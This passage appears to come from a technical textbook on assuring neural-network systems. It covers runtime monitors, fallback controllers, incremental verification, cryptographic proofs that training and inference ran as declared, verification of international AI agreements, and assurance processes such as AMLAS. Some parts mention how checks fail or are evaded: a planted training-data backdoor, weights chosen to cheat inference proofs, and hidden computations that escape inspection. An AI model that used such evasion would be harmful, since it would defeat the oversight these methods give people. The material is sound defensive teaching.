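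The sensor errors in this estimate can add up to 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1. The permitted shift is also at most 1, so an estimate above 2 in either direction proves that an assumption has failed. A monitor with this threshold gives no false alarms, but it can miss a shift of 3, because sensor error may reduce the estimate to 2. A lower threshold would catch more of these shifts, but it would also raise alarms in permitted wind.

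The estimate also comes one step late, since it needs the reading that follows the shift. The limit on sensor error is harder to check, because with a single sensor there is nothing to compare the readings with. Watching only the car's position would not help, because by the time a reading exceeds 3.25, the car has already left the road.

### Rules about time

Many requirements concern a sequence of events. For example, the gap to the car ahead must always stay above 10 metres, or the car must brake within half a second once the gap falls below 15 metres. Signal temporal logic (STL) gives such rules an exact meaning. A monitor takes in a stream of measurements and outputs either a verdict or a number called the robustness, which is positive if the rule holds and negative if the system has broken it. If the smallest gap so far is 12 metres, the first rule has a robustness of 2. A monitor can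 detect during a journey that an "always" rule has been broken, but it can't confirm that the rule held until the journey ends.

Monitoring takes little computation. At 50 readings a second, a rule about the last five seconds needs at most 250 stored numbers and a few comparisons per reading. Errors come mainly from the sensors. If the measured gap can be wrong by 0.25 metres, a monitor that raises the alarm when the measurement falls below 10.25 metres misses no violation, but it can give false alarms at true gaps of up to 10.5 metres. For the most advanced form of monitoring, Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026), in *AI Application Operations*, recommend a probabilistic version of STL, which lets engineers write rules about uncertain events, such as a limit on the probability that the gap becomes too small.

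### Inputs outside the operational design domain

For the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, ten comparisons establish whether the five inputs lie within their ranges. No such test exists for camera images, so detectors measure how far a new image is from familiar ones. A typical detector works like this:

1. Before deployment, the team runs the network on images from inside the ODD and records the values in one of its last layers.
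2. It computes the mean of these values and how they vary together.
3. In operation, the detector computes how far the new image's values are from that mean.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the detector reports the image as unfamiliar.

If the layer has 512 values, the detector stores a table of about 262,000 numbers, or one megabyte, and needs roughly as many multiplications per image. Both are small compared with what a large image network needs. Measuring the disagreement among five separately trained networks, another common surrogate, takes five times the memory and computation of a single network.

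The team can choose the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate, which depends on which unfamiliar images turn up. With the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on familiar images, about one per cent of similar images cause an alarm, or 18 alarms a minute at 30 images a second. Even a good detector can give mostly false alarms. With the same threshold, if one image in 10,000 is outside the ODD and the detector catches 95 per cent of those, a million images produce 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

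Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues review many detectors but report no error rates of their own. They write that nobody yet fully understands where these methods work, and that other researchers have disputed the published accuracy of many detectors of adversarial attacks. The need for detectors is clearer. In one study they cite, networks found a markedly smaller share of polyps when the medical centre or lighting changed, even though developers had trained them with methods meant to prevent this.

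A system may need a monitor for each requirement on each input, intermediate result and output. To save computation, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues advise installing monitors only where someone has identified a threat. Using fewer monitors also limits false alarms. Twelve independent monitors, each with a false-alarm rate of one per cent, raise at least one false alarm on more than 11 per cent of inputs.

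### Predicting a violation

A monitor that applies a rule to past measurements reports a violation only once it has happened. A predictive monitor forecasts the next few seconds and applies the rule to the forecast. Since forecasts can be wrong, it needs a safety margin, which conformal prediction can provide. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) defines the error as

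R = robustness of the forecast − true robustness

A large R means the forecast was too optimistic. Suppose a team computes R for 99 recorded drives and uses the 95th smallest value, 3 metres, as its margin. On another drive from the same distribution, the true robustness is at least the forecast robustness minus 3, with probability at least 95 per cent. If the monitor forecasts that the gap will shrink to 14 metres, the forecast robustness is 4 and the lower limit is 1, so the monitor gives no alarm. A forecast of 12 metres gives a lower limit of −1, which triggers an alarm.

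The monitor therefore fails to warn of a violation on at most five per cent of all drives. It may still catch far fewer than 95 per cent of violations. If only two per cent of drives contain one, the monitor could miss every violation and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also does not limit false alarms, which depend on the quality of the forecasts. At run time, the margin requires one stored number and one subtraction, so almost all of the delay comes from the forecast.

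The strength of a guarantee also depends on whether it limits errors by moment or by episode. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) reports results for calibration by random moments and by whole episodes, both with a permitted error of ten per cent. A limit on the share of moments with an error still allows an error in every episode, while a limit on the share of episodes with an error rules that out.

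### When the data shift

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* applies a robust version of conformal prediction to STL. This version allows for a limited difference between the calibration data and the new data. One way to measure the difference is the total variation distance, the largest amount by which the probability of any event differs between the two distributions. If this distance is at most 0.03, the guarantee falls from 95 per cent to no less than 92 per cent. The team can restore 95 per cent by using the 98th percentile as its margin, which requires at least 49 calibration drives. If the distance could be 0.05, the team would need a margin that is never exceeded, and no finite number of drives can establish one. Someone also has to state how large the shift may become, because the team cannot determine this from the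 old data.

Test results also become less reliable when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a network fails on 1 per cent of dusk images and on no others. If the share of dusk images rises from 1 per cent to 30 per cent in winter, the overall failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. Every one of these images may lie inside the operational design domain, so a detector that examines images one at a time can miss the change. To detect it, the team has to compare the mix of recent images with the mix in the test set.

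A predictive monitor has an advantage because the actual outcome is known a few seconds after each forecast. Among 200 independent forecasts, about ten should have errors larger than the 95 per cent margin. If 20 do, the distribution has probably changed. The pedestrian camera's output can be checked this way only if someone labels its images.

### Switching to a simpler controller

An alarm is useful only if something can respond to it in time. In a Simplex architecture, a network normally controls the system, and a switch hands control to a simpler, verified controller when necessary.

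Suppose a network drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 20²/(2 · 5) = 40 metres to stop. If half a second passes between the alarm and the start of braking, it needs 50 metres. If the network, still in control during that half second, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the total rises to about 54 metres. If the alarm comes only 45 metres from the obstacle, the car hits it at about 7 metres per second even if the network doesn't accelerate.

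The team therefore has to prove that the fallback controller is safe from every state in some set, and that the switch acts before the system can leave this set, whatever the network commands. Reachability analysis can support both proofs. Neither proof relies on any property of the network, so both remain valid after retraining. This makes a fallback controller one of the strongest forms of assurance available for a network that nobody can verify. However, the switch will sometimes take over when the network would have kept the system safe.

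The method requires a safe action, which is easier to find for a car, which can stop, than for an aircraft in flight. The switch also needs accurate information about the state. If its distance reading comes from the same camera network that failed to detect a pedestrian, the switch will not activate.

### Verifying the monitor

A monitor is also software and can be wrong. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues make testing it a separate step before deployment. They expect this to be easier than testing the network, because the monitor gives a yes-or-no verdict and the team can feed it artificially altered data. Such tests cover only the alterations that someone thought of. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector misses fewer than one per cent of unfamiliar inputs, the team would have to test it on about 300 independent ones without a miss.

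Monitors for temporal rules are easier to verify. Engineers can write a contract for the code and use tools like those in Airbus's process to prove that the code meets it. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend recalibrating all monitors at regular intervals and keeping logs so that the team can find failures that went unnoticed.

### Reusing the case splits of an old proof

Developers often use records from operation to update a network, but the old proof does not cover the new version. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) shows how to reuse part of that proof. A branch-and-bound proof leaves a tree of case splits, such as "neuron 12 active" and "neuron 12 inactive". The final cases cover every possibility regardless of the weights, so they remain complete for an updated network with the same architecture. The paper's tool, IVAN, starts from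 these cases and computes new bounds with the new weights. If the bound for a case no longer proves the property, IVAN splits that case further.

The new proof is as sound as one from scratch because IVAN reuses only the old proof's tree of cases, not its bounds. A poorly matching tree makes verification slower but cannot lead to a false proof.

A tree with n final cases has n − 1 intermediate ones. If the new network needs the same splits, skipping the intermediate cases saves about half of the bound calculations. IVAN saves more by removing splits that did little to tighten the bounds in the old proof. In the most favourable example, this reduced a tree from 345 nodes to 28, of which 14 were final cases, and the time fell from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds.

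The table shows the speed-up over verification from scratch for five image classifiers. Values below 1 mean that reuse was slower.

| Network | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Random change of 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
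| CIFAR-10, wider | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

For ACAS Xu, where the verifier splits input ranges instead of neurons, the speed-up was 9.5 times with 16-bit weights and 3.1 times with 8-bit weights. Reuse thus works well for small changes, but it slowed verification for four of the five classifiers when the random change was ten per cent.

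When an update changes only the last layer, Ugare and colleagues can calculate how much change the old splits are certain to tolerate. The limit is the margin by which the old proof succeeded, divided by the largest possible size of the layer's input and by a constant that depends on the property. For a property that compares two classes, the constant is √2. If the margin is 0.5 and the input size is at most 10, the limit is then about 0.035, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the weight changes. Spread evenly over 2,560 weights, that is 0.0007 per weight, less than the typical rounding error when weights between −1 and 1 are converted to 8-bit integers. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the old splits will work after quantisation in this example, although they may.

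Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, reordered the old cases so that their tool, Olive, starts with those most likely to contain a counterexample and can stop if it finds one. After 12 per cent of the weights of a small MNIST network were removed, Olive was 36 times as fast as verification from scratch, while IVAN was 2.3 times as fast. Where the property held, the two tools performed about equally because both had to examine every case.

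Olive's average speed-up was higher than IVAN's in 14 of 15 settings, but IVAN solved 105 of the problems that the verifier starting from scratch had not finished within the time limit, while Olive's two versions solved 85 and 78. The comparison also probably understates what a team can achieve without reuse, and a fast verifier that starts from scratch may beat a slower one that reuses a proof. Zhang and colleagues found α,β-CROWN only slightly faster than their baseline in most settings, but α,β-CROWN normally does much of its work on a graphics processor, and the machine they list has 60 virtual processors and no graphics processor.

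### Proving more than one version at once

A team can also prepare for updates by proving a property for whole intervals of weights, like those that Abstract Gradient Training computes. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes how to do this. An update then needs a new proof only if it moves a weight outside its interval. But intervals wide enough to cover rounding to 8-bit integers can widen the computed ranges so much that many properties become impossible to prove.

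Other methods save work among similar queries about one network, such as a separate query for each group of pixels that an attacker might change. The verifier first proves that all values inside a certain box at layer k lead to the right answer. This box is called a template. If a later query produces only values inside it, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, derive a formula for the benefit, which in simplified form is

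speed-up = 1 / (1 + overhead − ρ · (L − k)/L)

Here L is the number of layers, ρ is the share of queries that fit a template, and the overhead is the relative time needed to make and compare templates. With seven layers, a template at layer 3, an overhead of 0.05 and 80 per cent of queries fitting, verification is about 1.7 times as fast. If no query fits, it is about five per cent slower.

In experiments, reusing templates at fixed layers made verification 1.91 times as fast for an MNIST network from certified training, where 87 per cent of queries fitted a template. For an adversarially trained network, only 0.5 per cent did, and verification slowed down by about nine per cent. The tool FastCert first tries 200 queries, then decides whether to use templates and, if so, how many and at which layers. It made verification 2.10 times as fast for the first network and 1.17 times as fast for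 the second. After an update to the network, the verifier has to prove each template again, because the proof used the old weights of the later layers.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that records combinations of active and inactive neurons it has found to be impossible and reuses them in later queries. This made the verifier up to 1.9 times as fast. The combinations stay impossible if the next query covers only part of the earlier input region, but only if the network's weights have not changed. A property proved for the larger region already holds for the smaller one, so the method helps when the earlier query ended with a counterexample, for instance in a search for the largest region in which a network is robust.

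### When verification has to start again

IVAN and Olive require the old and new networks to have the same architecture. Even then, retraining from new random weights usually means restarting verification. A given neuron may respond to something different in the new network, so there is little reason to expect an old split on it to help. Splits on input ranges may still be useful, because they refer to quantities such as speeds and angles that mean the same in both networks. Continued training from the old weights is an intermediate case. The tests of IVAN and Olive described here used quantisation, pruning and random changes, so their speed-ups are weak evidence about networks trained further on new data.

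| Change | What the team can keep | What it has to do again |
|---|---|---|
| Small change of weights | The old case splits | Bounds for every case, tests of the network, calibration of monitors that use it |
| New architecture or new random starting weights | Proofs that hold for any network meeting the specification | All verification of the network, tests and calibration |
| Smaller input region, same weights | All proofs about the network | Statistical claims, if the distribution of inputs changes |
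| Larger input region, same weights | Proofs for the old region | Verification of the added region, tests and calibration |
| New brakes or other changes to the vehicle | Proofs about the network alone | The closed-loop proof and the condition for switching to the fallback controller |

When the team replaces a network, how much of the closed-loop verification it has to redo depends on the form of the original proof. The induction proof for the car in the crosswind still holds for any new network that meets the specification. Reachability analysis uses the network's weights, so the team has to repeat it after every update.

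## Proving that training and inference ran as declared

A proof, test result or calibration applies only to the weights it was produced for. A team that runs its own network can check that the installed file has the same hash as the one it verified, but a customer who sends a prompt to a company's server has no file to check. The company could save money by answering with a smaller model than it advertises. Similarly, a contractor hired to fine-tune a model could skip part of the data. Execution proofs can reveal both kinds of cheating without disclosing the weights or the data.

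### One layer, step by step

Suppose a neuron multiplies four inputs by four weights, adds the products and applies ReLU:

w = (2, 1, 3, 1), x = (1, 4, 2, 3), sum of products = 2 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 15

The customer knows x and wants to be sure of the 15 without seeing w. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three building blocks that recur in such proofs: commitment, sumcheck and lookup. These building blocks work with whole numbers, so the company first rounds the weights and inputs to a fixed number of digits.

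Before any question arrives, the company publishes a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the weights. If it later changes the weights, they will no longer match the fingerprint. The company can "open" the commitment by revealing one value computed from the weights and proving that this value is consistent with the fingerprint.

Sumcheck replaces the long sum by a check at random points. The company splits each list in half and draws a straight line from each number in the first half to its partner in the second:

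w(t) = (2 + t, 1), x(t) = (1 + t, 4 − t)

At t = 0 these are the first halves of the lists, and at t = 1 the second halves. The company multiplies and adds them, and sends the customer the result:

g(t) = (2 + t)(1 + t) + 1 · (4 − t) = t² + 2t + 6

The customer checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 9 = 15 and picks a random value, say t = 5. The company then has to show that the shorter lists (7, 1) and (6, −1) give g(5) = 41. It sends 42t² − 85t + 42, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 41. The customer picks t = 3, where the formula gives 165. Each list has shrunk to a single number, −11 for the weights and −15 for the inputs, and their product is also 165. The customer can calculate −15 from x, and the company opens its commitment to prove the −11.

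If the company claims 16 instead of 15, it has to send a wrong formula in the first round. Two different quadratic formulas agree for at most two values of t. With 256-bit numbers, the chance that the customer picks one of these values is about 2 in 10⁷⁷. If the customer picks any other value, the company has to prove another false sum in the next round, and in the end its claim contradicts the commitment.

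The ReLU is not a sum of products, so it needs a lookup. Both sides agree on a table that lists each permitted input with its correct output, such as (−3, 0) and (15, 15), and the company proves that its input-output pair appears in the table. The same method covers the exponentials and square roots in a language model.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) links the layers from back to front. The proof for each layer turns a claim about that layer's outputs into a claim about its inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs, until only the prompt and the committed weights remain. In a zero-knowledge proof, the company also masks the values it sends so they reveal nothing about the weights. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) explains how a hash function can supply the random values in place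 of the customer, so anyone can check the finished proof later without contacting the company.

### Linking the proofs into a pipeline

Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, propose a chain of proofs in six steps: checking where the raw data come from, turning them into training data, training, evaluation, inference, and "unlearning", which removes the influence of individual examples later. Commitments connect the steps. Write C_D for the commitment to the training data and C_W for the commitment to the weights:

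- **Data:** the data behind C_D result from applying the declared selection and conversion to signed originals.
- **Training:** the weights behind C_W result from running the declared procedure on the data behind C_D.
- **Evaluation:** the model behind C_W reaches a certain score on a benchmark.
- **Inference:** the output y is what the model behind C_W computes for the input x.

Each proof refers to a commitment that an earlier proof also uses, much as each tool in the Airbus process supplies an assumption that another tool needs. A customer who checks all the proofs knows where y came from. Balan and colleagues advise against a single proof of everything because it would need redesigning for new architectures and data formats, the company would have to prove the training again with every answer, and methods that suit training may not suit inference.

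In 2025, they knew of no implementation of the whole chain and found two links missing. One is the link between raw data and training data. A camera can sign a photograph, but the signature no longer matches once someone crops or resizes the image. Researchers have built proofs for such edits, and some of these proofs take less than a second even for very large images. But hardly anyone has proved the other steps, in which developers filter the data, often with another AI model whose decisions would need their own proofs, and then decompress and convert what remains.

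The other missing link is between training and inference. Proof systems for the two often round the weights differently, so the weights committed to in training don't match those committed to in inference. ZKAudit, an earlier system, shows that the two can be linked. Its training proof took 328 seconds per step for an image network with 3.5 million parameters, according to figures that Liang and colleagues collected. The survey by Scaramuzza and colleagues found that most research deals with inference, and that much less deals with data preparation and training.

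The team could add a behaviour guarantee to this chain by committing to the weights it had verified. But execution proofs normally cover a copy of the network with rounded weights, so the team would have to verify that copy and use it in the product.

### Why proving is slow and checking is fast

A sum of a million products takes 20 rounds, so the customer checks 20 short formulas. The company has to process all million pairs in the first round, half a million in the second, and so on. It has to do this for every sum in the network.

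Xia and colleagues give further reasons why proofs take the company so much computation. AI processors are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but many proof systems use 256-bit numbers, and multiplying two of these takes several ordinary multiplications. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value as well as the weights. One fine-tuning step of a model with seven billion parameters allocates about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, and it fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the program handles one layer at a time. Committing to all these values also takes time. With one scheme, committing to and proving a single list of 268 million numbers took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor.

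Training steps are harder to prove than answers. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgul, Borg and colleagues, 2025), this is because the proof must include the gradients, the optimiser's internal state and the random sampling of data.

### Published and measured costs

Xia and colleagues collected the times developers report for their own systems. The low-rank fine-tuning in the table leaves the original weights fixed and trains only a small set of added ones. Tokens are the words or word pieces a language model processes.

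| What the proof covers | Parameters | Reported proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 s | One A100 graphics processor, 40 GB |
| A whole generated text | 124 million | Up to 174 tokens a minute | Server processor |
| One low-rank fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122–249 s | One A100, 80 GB |
| One low-rank fine-tuning step, another system | Not reported | 17–31 s | Two to four 80 GB graphics processors |
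| Audit of a finished model on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41–59 s | One A100, 40 GB |
| The same audit | 13 billion | 131 s | One A100, 40 GB |

The rows are not directly comparable because the systems differ in security level, rounding and input length. The vendor Attestable claims in a blog post, which has not been peer reviewed, that it proved 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters on one H100, a newer processor. Per token, that would be about 20 times as fast as the 803-second system, with a model more than twice as large.

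Xia and colleagues also ran several systems themselves. For inference, they tested a revised public version of zkLLM, the system behind the 803-second figure, on a model with seven billion parameters. One layer took 47.8 seconds for 2,048 tokens. At that rate, all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes, nearly twice the published time for a model almost twice as large, although the code and processor variant differed. They also found that this version did not tie the weight values to the claim, so a proof still passed after the weights had changed. The defect is in the code, not the method, but the customer would see only a valid proof, so the proof software also needs checking.

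VeriLoRA reports that proving a step of low-rank fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as running it. For a model with seven billion parameters, Xia and colleagues measured proving times of 38 seconds for 64 tokens and 253 seconds for 2,048 tokens, which were 5,000 and 11,100 times as long as running the step. These proving times are of the same order as VeriLoRA's, so the ratios probably differ mostly because the running times do. At the higher ratio, 1,000 steps would take 23 seconds to run and about 70 hours to prove. A company that also proved its model's answers would need further computation for as long as the service ran.

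Checking could be slow too, taking almost 40 seconds for the 253-second proof. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens, the proof needed up to 56 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than the smaller A100 has.

These figures are for fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a system that proves complete training steps, in which every weight changes. It took 882 seconds per step for an image network with ten million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

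### Auditing the finished model

Liang and colleagues avoid most of this cost by not proving the training at all. Their protocol has a fixed order:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the average loss on a text, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts.
4. The developer runs the model on them and proves the resulting value.

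The developer cannot tune the model to the test because the weights are fixed before the texts are known. The proof covers one pass through the model, however long the training lasted, and checking it takes less than half a second. The auditor can change the measure to compare how well the model handles texts from two groups of people, or to test whether it has memorised a particular document.

The times in the table are sums of separate measurements for each kind of operation, made on artificial data of the right dimensions. They cover only the main operations and exclude the commitment, which takes roughly half an hour for the largest model at the measured rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. The developer can reuse the commitment in later audits. The "proof of training" is a test score that the developer cannot falsify, and its value depends on the auditor's choice of texts.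 Despite its name, it does not establish which data or procedure produced the weights.

A proof of inference shows that a company ran the weights it committed to, which may be less than customers expect. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which the company keeps the advertised architecture and number of parameters but chooses weights that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model. The proof is still valid. To rule this out, the customer needs evidence about the weights themselves, such as an audit result for the same commitment.

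### Trusted hardware, re-execution and fingerprints

Other methods need far less computation but require more trust. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that runs a program in isolation and signs a statement about which program it ran. It is fast, but customers have to trust the manufacturer and the protection. Researchers have found ways to attack AI programs inside such environments. Xia and colleagues cite a system that commits to intermediate values during fine-tuning and later recomputes a random sample of them in trusted hardware. The system lengthened training by 11 to 36 per cent and, for a model with 14 billion parameters, had to store 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples.

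In re-execution, someone else repeats part of the training and compares the results. Because of rounding, even an honest repetition on another graphics processor gives slightly different numbers. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, therefore set a limit based on how far the gradients of honest runs differ between processors. The contractor saves the training state at regular intervals and commits to the saved states. A committee then repeats randomly chosen intervals and rejects the work if the gradients differ by more than the limit. The method added 14.3 per cent to the computation. None of the five kinds of attack tested succeeded, and under fixed settings the method rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest intervals. The model's owner has to trust that most of the committee are honest and that whoever set the limit did so correctly. The committee also needs access to the data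 it replays, and the method does not aim to detect deviations too small to show in the gradients.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines re-execution with fingerprints. After every update, a program on the trainer's machine records a fingerprint of the weights, designed to reveal any change that affects only a few weights. The program also repeats one per cent of the updates, chosen at random. If a trainer falsifies 300 updates, the chance that the program repeats none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about five per cent. A single false update would escape this check 99 times out of 100. With the program running, training a two-billion-parameter language model on two graphics processors took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory.

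The practical version relies on a deliberately obscured program that signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot imitate or alter the program, which is a strong assumption because the trainer controls the machine.

The checks that need the least computation examine only the finished model, for instance by testing whether it has memorised the examples it should have seen. They can support a claim that the trainer used certain data. But Liu and Sharma found that such a test does not reliably detect additional, undeclared data, and Su and colleagues point out that a contractor can skip work and still pass.

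| Method | Added cost in the cited tests | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Execution proof of every step | 5,000 to 11,100 times the plain step | Cryptographic assumptions and the proof software |
| Sampled checks in trusted hardware | 11–36% | The chip's manufacturer and its protection |
| Re-execution by a committee | 14.3% | Most of the committee, and the limit for honest differences |
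| Fingerprints with occasional re-execution | Up to 19% more time | An obscured program on the trainer's machine |

Only the methods in the last three rows currently require little enough computation to use when training a large model. Xia and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the company commits to every step while training and produces zero-knowledge proofs only for a random sample of steps. Nobody has yet worked out how little computation the continuous commitments could require.

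### Agreements between states

Two rival states that agree to limit AI development have a harder problem, because neither will trust the other's chips, auditors or software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, considers rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. One such rule might require that before developers deploy a model widely, they test whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain.

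Inspectors would have to establish that the declared computations ran as described and followed the rules, and that there were no undeclared ones. An execution proof can help only with the declared computations. A state could supply a valid proof for one training run while carrying out a forbidden run on other chips.

Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each meant to provide largely independent evidence:

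- security features built into AI chips, which record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors, such as power meters, combined with partial re-execution on chips that both sides have secured
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Inspectors use the sensors to account for a data centre's total computation. If the declared runs explain only 80 per cent of the computation implied by the power readings, inspectors have to ask what the rest was for. Sensors in known data centres cannot reveal a hidden one, but an employee or an intelligence service might.

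States could introduce the last three layers with relatively little preparation, but it is uncertain how well they would work. A determined state could probably get round the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems, such as how to detect a hidden backdoor in a chip or recognise a forbidden computation from network traffic. Baker and colleagues also warn that inspections could expose trade secrets and concentrate power, so they would limit inspections to very large projects and use methods that keep models and data confidential.

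### Faithful training of an unsafe model

Even perfect verification that a developer followed a technical rule does not show that the rule serves its purpose. Baker and colleagues give the example of a limit on operations in a training run. Inspectors may confirm that a developer stayed within the limit, but someone still has to show that models trained within it are acceptably safe. Liang and colleagues likewise warn against reading their certificate as a general guarantee of safety.

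An execution proof also cannot correct the data it refers to. If an attacker has planted the yellow-sticker backdoor in the training set and the developer commits to this data without noticing, the developer can still prove that every training step followed the declared procedure. When the network later reads a stop sign with a sticker as "yield", the developer can also prove that the declared model gave this answer.

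## Process standards and assurance cases that link the stages

An assurance case uses a written argument to combine a proof, a test score, an execution proof and a year of monitoring records into one conclusion. No program can combine them, because they are not statements in a common formal language. Process standards specify which questions a team must answer at each stage and which documents it must produce, so that the next team or a regulator can check the answers.

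### From claim to evidence

An assurance case starts with a claim. The team splits it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for some piece of evidence to support it. Part of a case for the pedestrian camera could look like this:

- **Claim:** The camera component meets its safety requirement on the roads where the car will drive.
- **Context:** Town roads in Britain, speeds up to 50 kilometres an hour, one camera model.
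- **Sub-claim 1:** A network that meets the requirement in pixels also gives the car what it needs in metres. *Evidence:* expert review and simulation.
- **Sub-claim 2:** The network meets the requirement in pixels. *Evidence:* results on images that played no part in training.
- **Sub-claim 3:** The network on the car's chip behaves like the one in the laboratory. *Evidence:* tests of the installed component.
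- **Assumption:** The people who analysed the car's hazards gave the camera the right requirement.

The team also has to justify the step from the sub-claims to the claim, because logic does not guarantee it here, unlike in Airbus's chain of tools. The written structure helps the team see which claims a change affects. If the supplier replaces the chip, sub-claim 3 and the claim above it lose their evidence, but the first two sub-claims keep theirs.

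A claim in an assurance case is rarely certain. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) treats a claim as acceptable when its support is grounded in reality well enough to justify the decisions that depend on the claim. Different teams could therefore write different but equally acceptable cases for the same system.

### One requirement through AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. In each stage, the team produces evidence and fills in a template argument drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram with separate symbols for claims, strategies, context, assumptions and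 evidence.

Suppose the hazard is that a car hits someone at a crossing. Several of the examples in the guidance concern this situation, and together they show how a requirement moves through the stages:

| Stage | What the team does with the requirement |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | Takes over the component's task from the car's safety analysis: at 50 metres from a crossing, identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position |
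| 2. Safety requirements | Makes the task measurable: position correct to within 5 pixels in each image, presence of any person in the defined area identified with an accuracy of at least 0.93, in all expected lighting and any pose |
| 3. Data management | Specifies images taken from the camera's position on the car, at all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, with headlights on rural roads and under street lights, and states exactly which point of a pedestrian the labels must mark |
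| 4. Model learning | Trains the network and tests it on a set of images kept for use during development |
| 5. Model verification | Checks each requirement from stage 2, using a third set of images |
| 6. Model deployment | Installs the network and tests the integrated component, including properties such as response time that depend on the hardware |

The team can also follow this trace backwards. If it finds in stage 5 that the network misses people under street lights, it can check whether the data from stage 3 contained enough images of them. It may also have to revise the requirement. The records are extensive. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system, reports that the method produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

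AMLAS covers only the learned component, and mainly networks trained on labelled data before the system enters service. Its stage 1 template includes an explicit assumption that the component received the right requirements. The safety case for the whole car has to support that assumption.

### What a complete trace can miss

A team can complete every row of this table and still have an unsafe camera. One weak point is the translation from metres to pixels in stage 2. Suppose that one metre at a distance of 50 metres spans 20 pixels, and that the camera sits 1.5 metres above a flat road. An error of five pixels sideways is then 25 centimetres, which seems accurate enough. But the car may work out the distance from where the person's feet touch the road, which is only 30 pixels below the horizon in the image. A network that meets a five-pixel requirement could then lead the car to place the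 person at 43 or 60 metres instead of 50.

The accuracy of 0.93 is also ambiguous, because two networks that fail in different ways can have the same score and the same documents at every stage. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car takes 3.6 seconds to cover 50 metres, and a camera with 30 images a second records about 108 images in that time. If a network misses each person in a random seven per cent of images, the car will almost certainly detect everyone within the first few. Another network might detect 93 out of 100 people in every image and never detect the other seven, perhaps because they wear dark coats.

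Hawkins and colleagues require the team to validate its requirements by expert review or simulation, which could reveal both problems. However, AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input, so completing the six stages does not establish what that level should be. Reviewers may also disagree. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) lists objective acceptance criteria as an unsolved problem, and notes that a process-based approach defines how to assess a case but not the conditions for accepting it. A checklist is faster and cheaper to audit, but it requires less reasoning about what makes the particular system safe.

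### EASA's W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) starts from the V-model, the usual development process for aircraft. On the left arm of the V, engineers break the system's requirements down into requirements for smaller parts. They build the parts at the bottom, then move up the right arm, testing the parts, the larger units and finally the whole system, each against the requirements at the same level on the left.

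This leaves no obvious place for training. EASA's W-shaped process, which runs in parallel with the V-model, gives the learned component two descents and two climbs:

1. **First descent:** The team sets requirements for the learned component, collects and prepares data, chooses the learning method and trains the model.
2. **First climb:** It verifies the result of training, and returns to the data or the learning method if the result is not good enough.
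3. **Second descent:** It implements the trained model on the hardware and software that will run it. EASA calls this version the inference model.
4. **Second climb:** It verifies the inference model, reviews the earlier verification of data and learning, and checks the component and then the system against their requirements.

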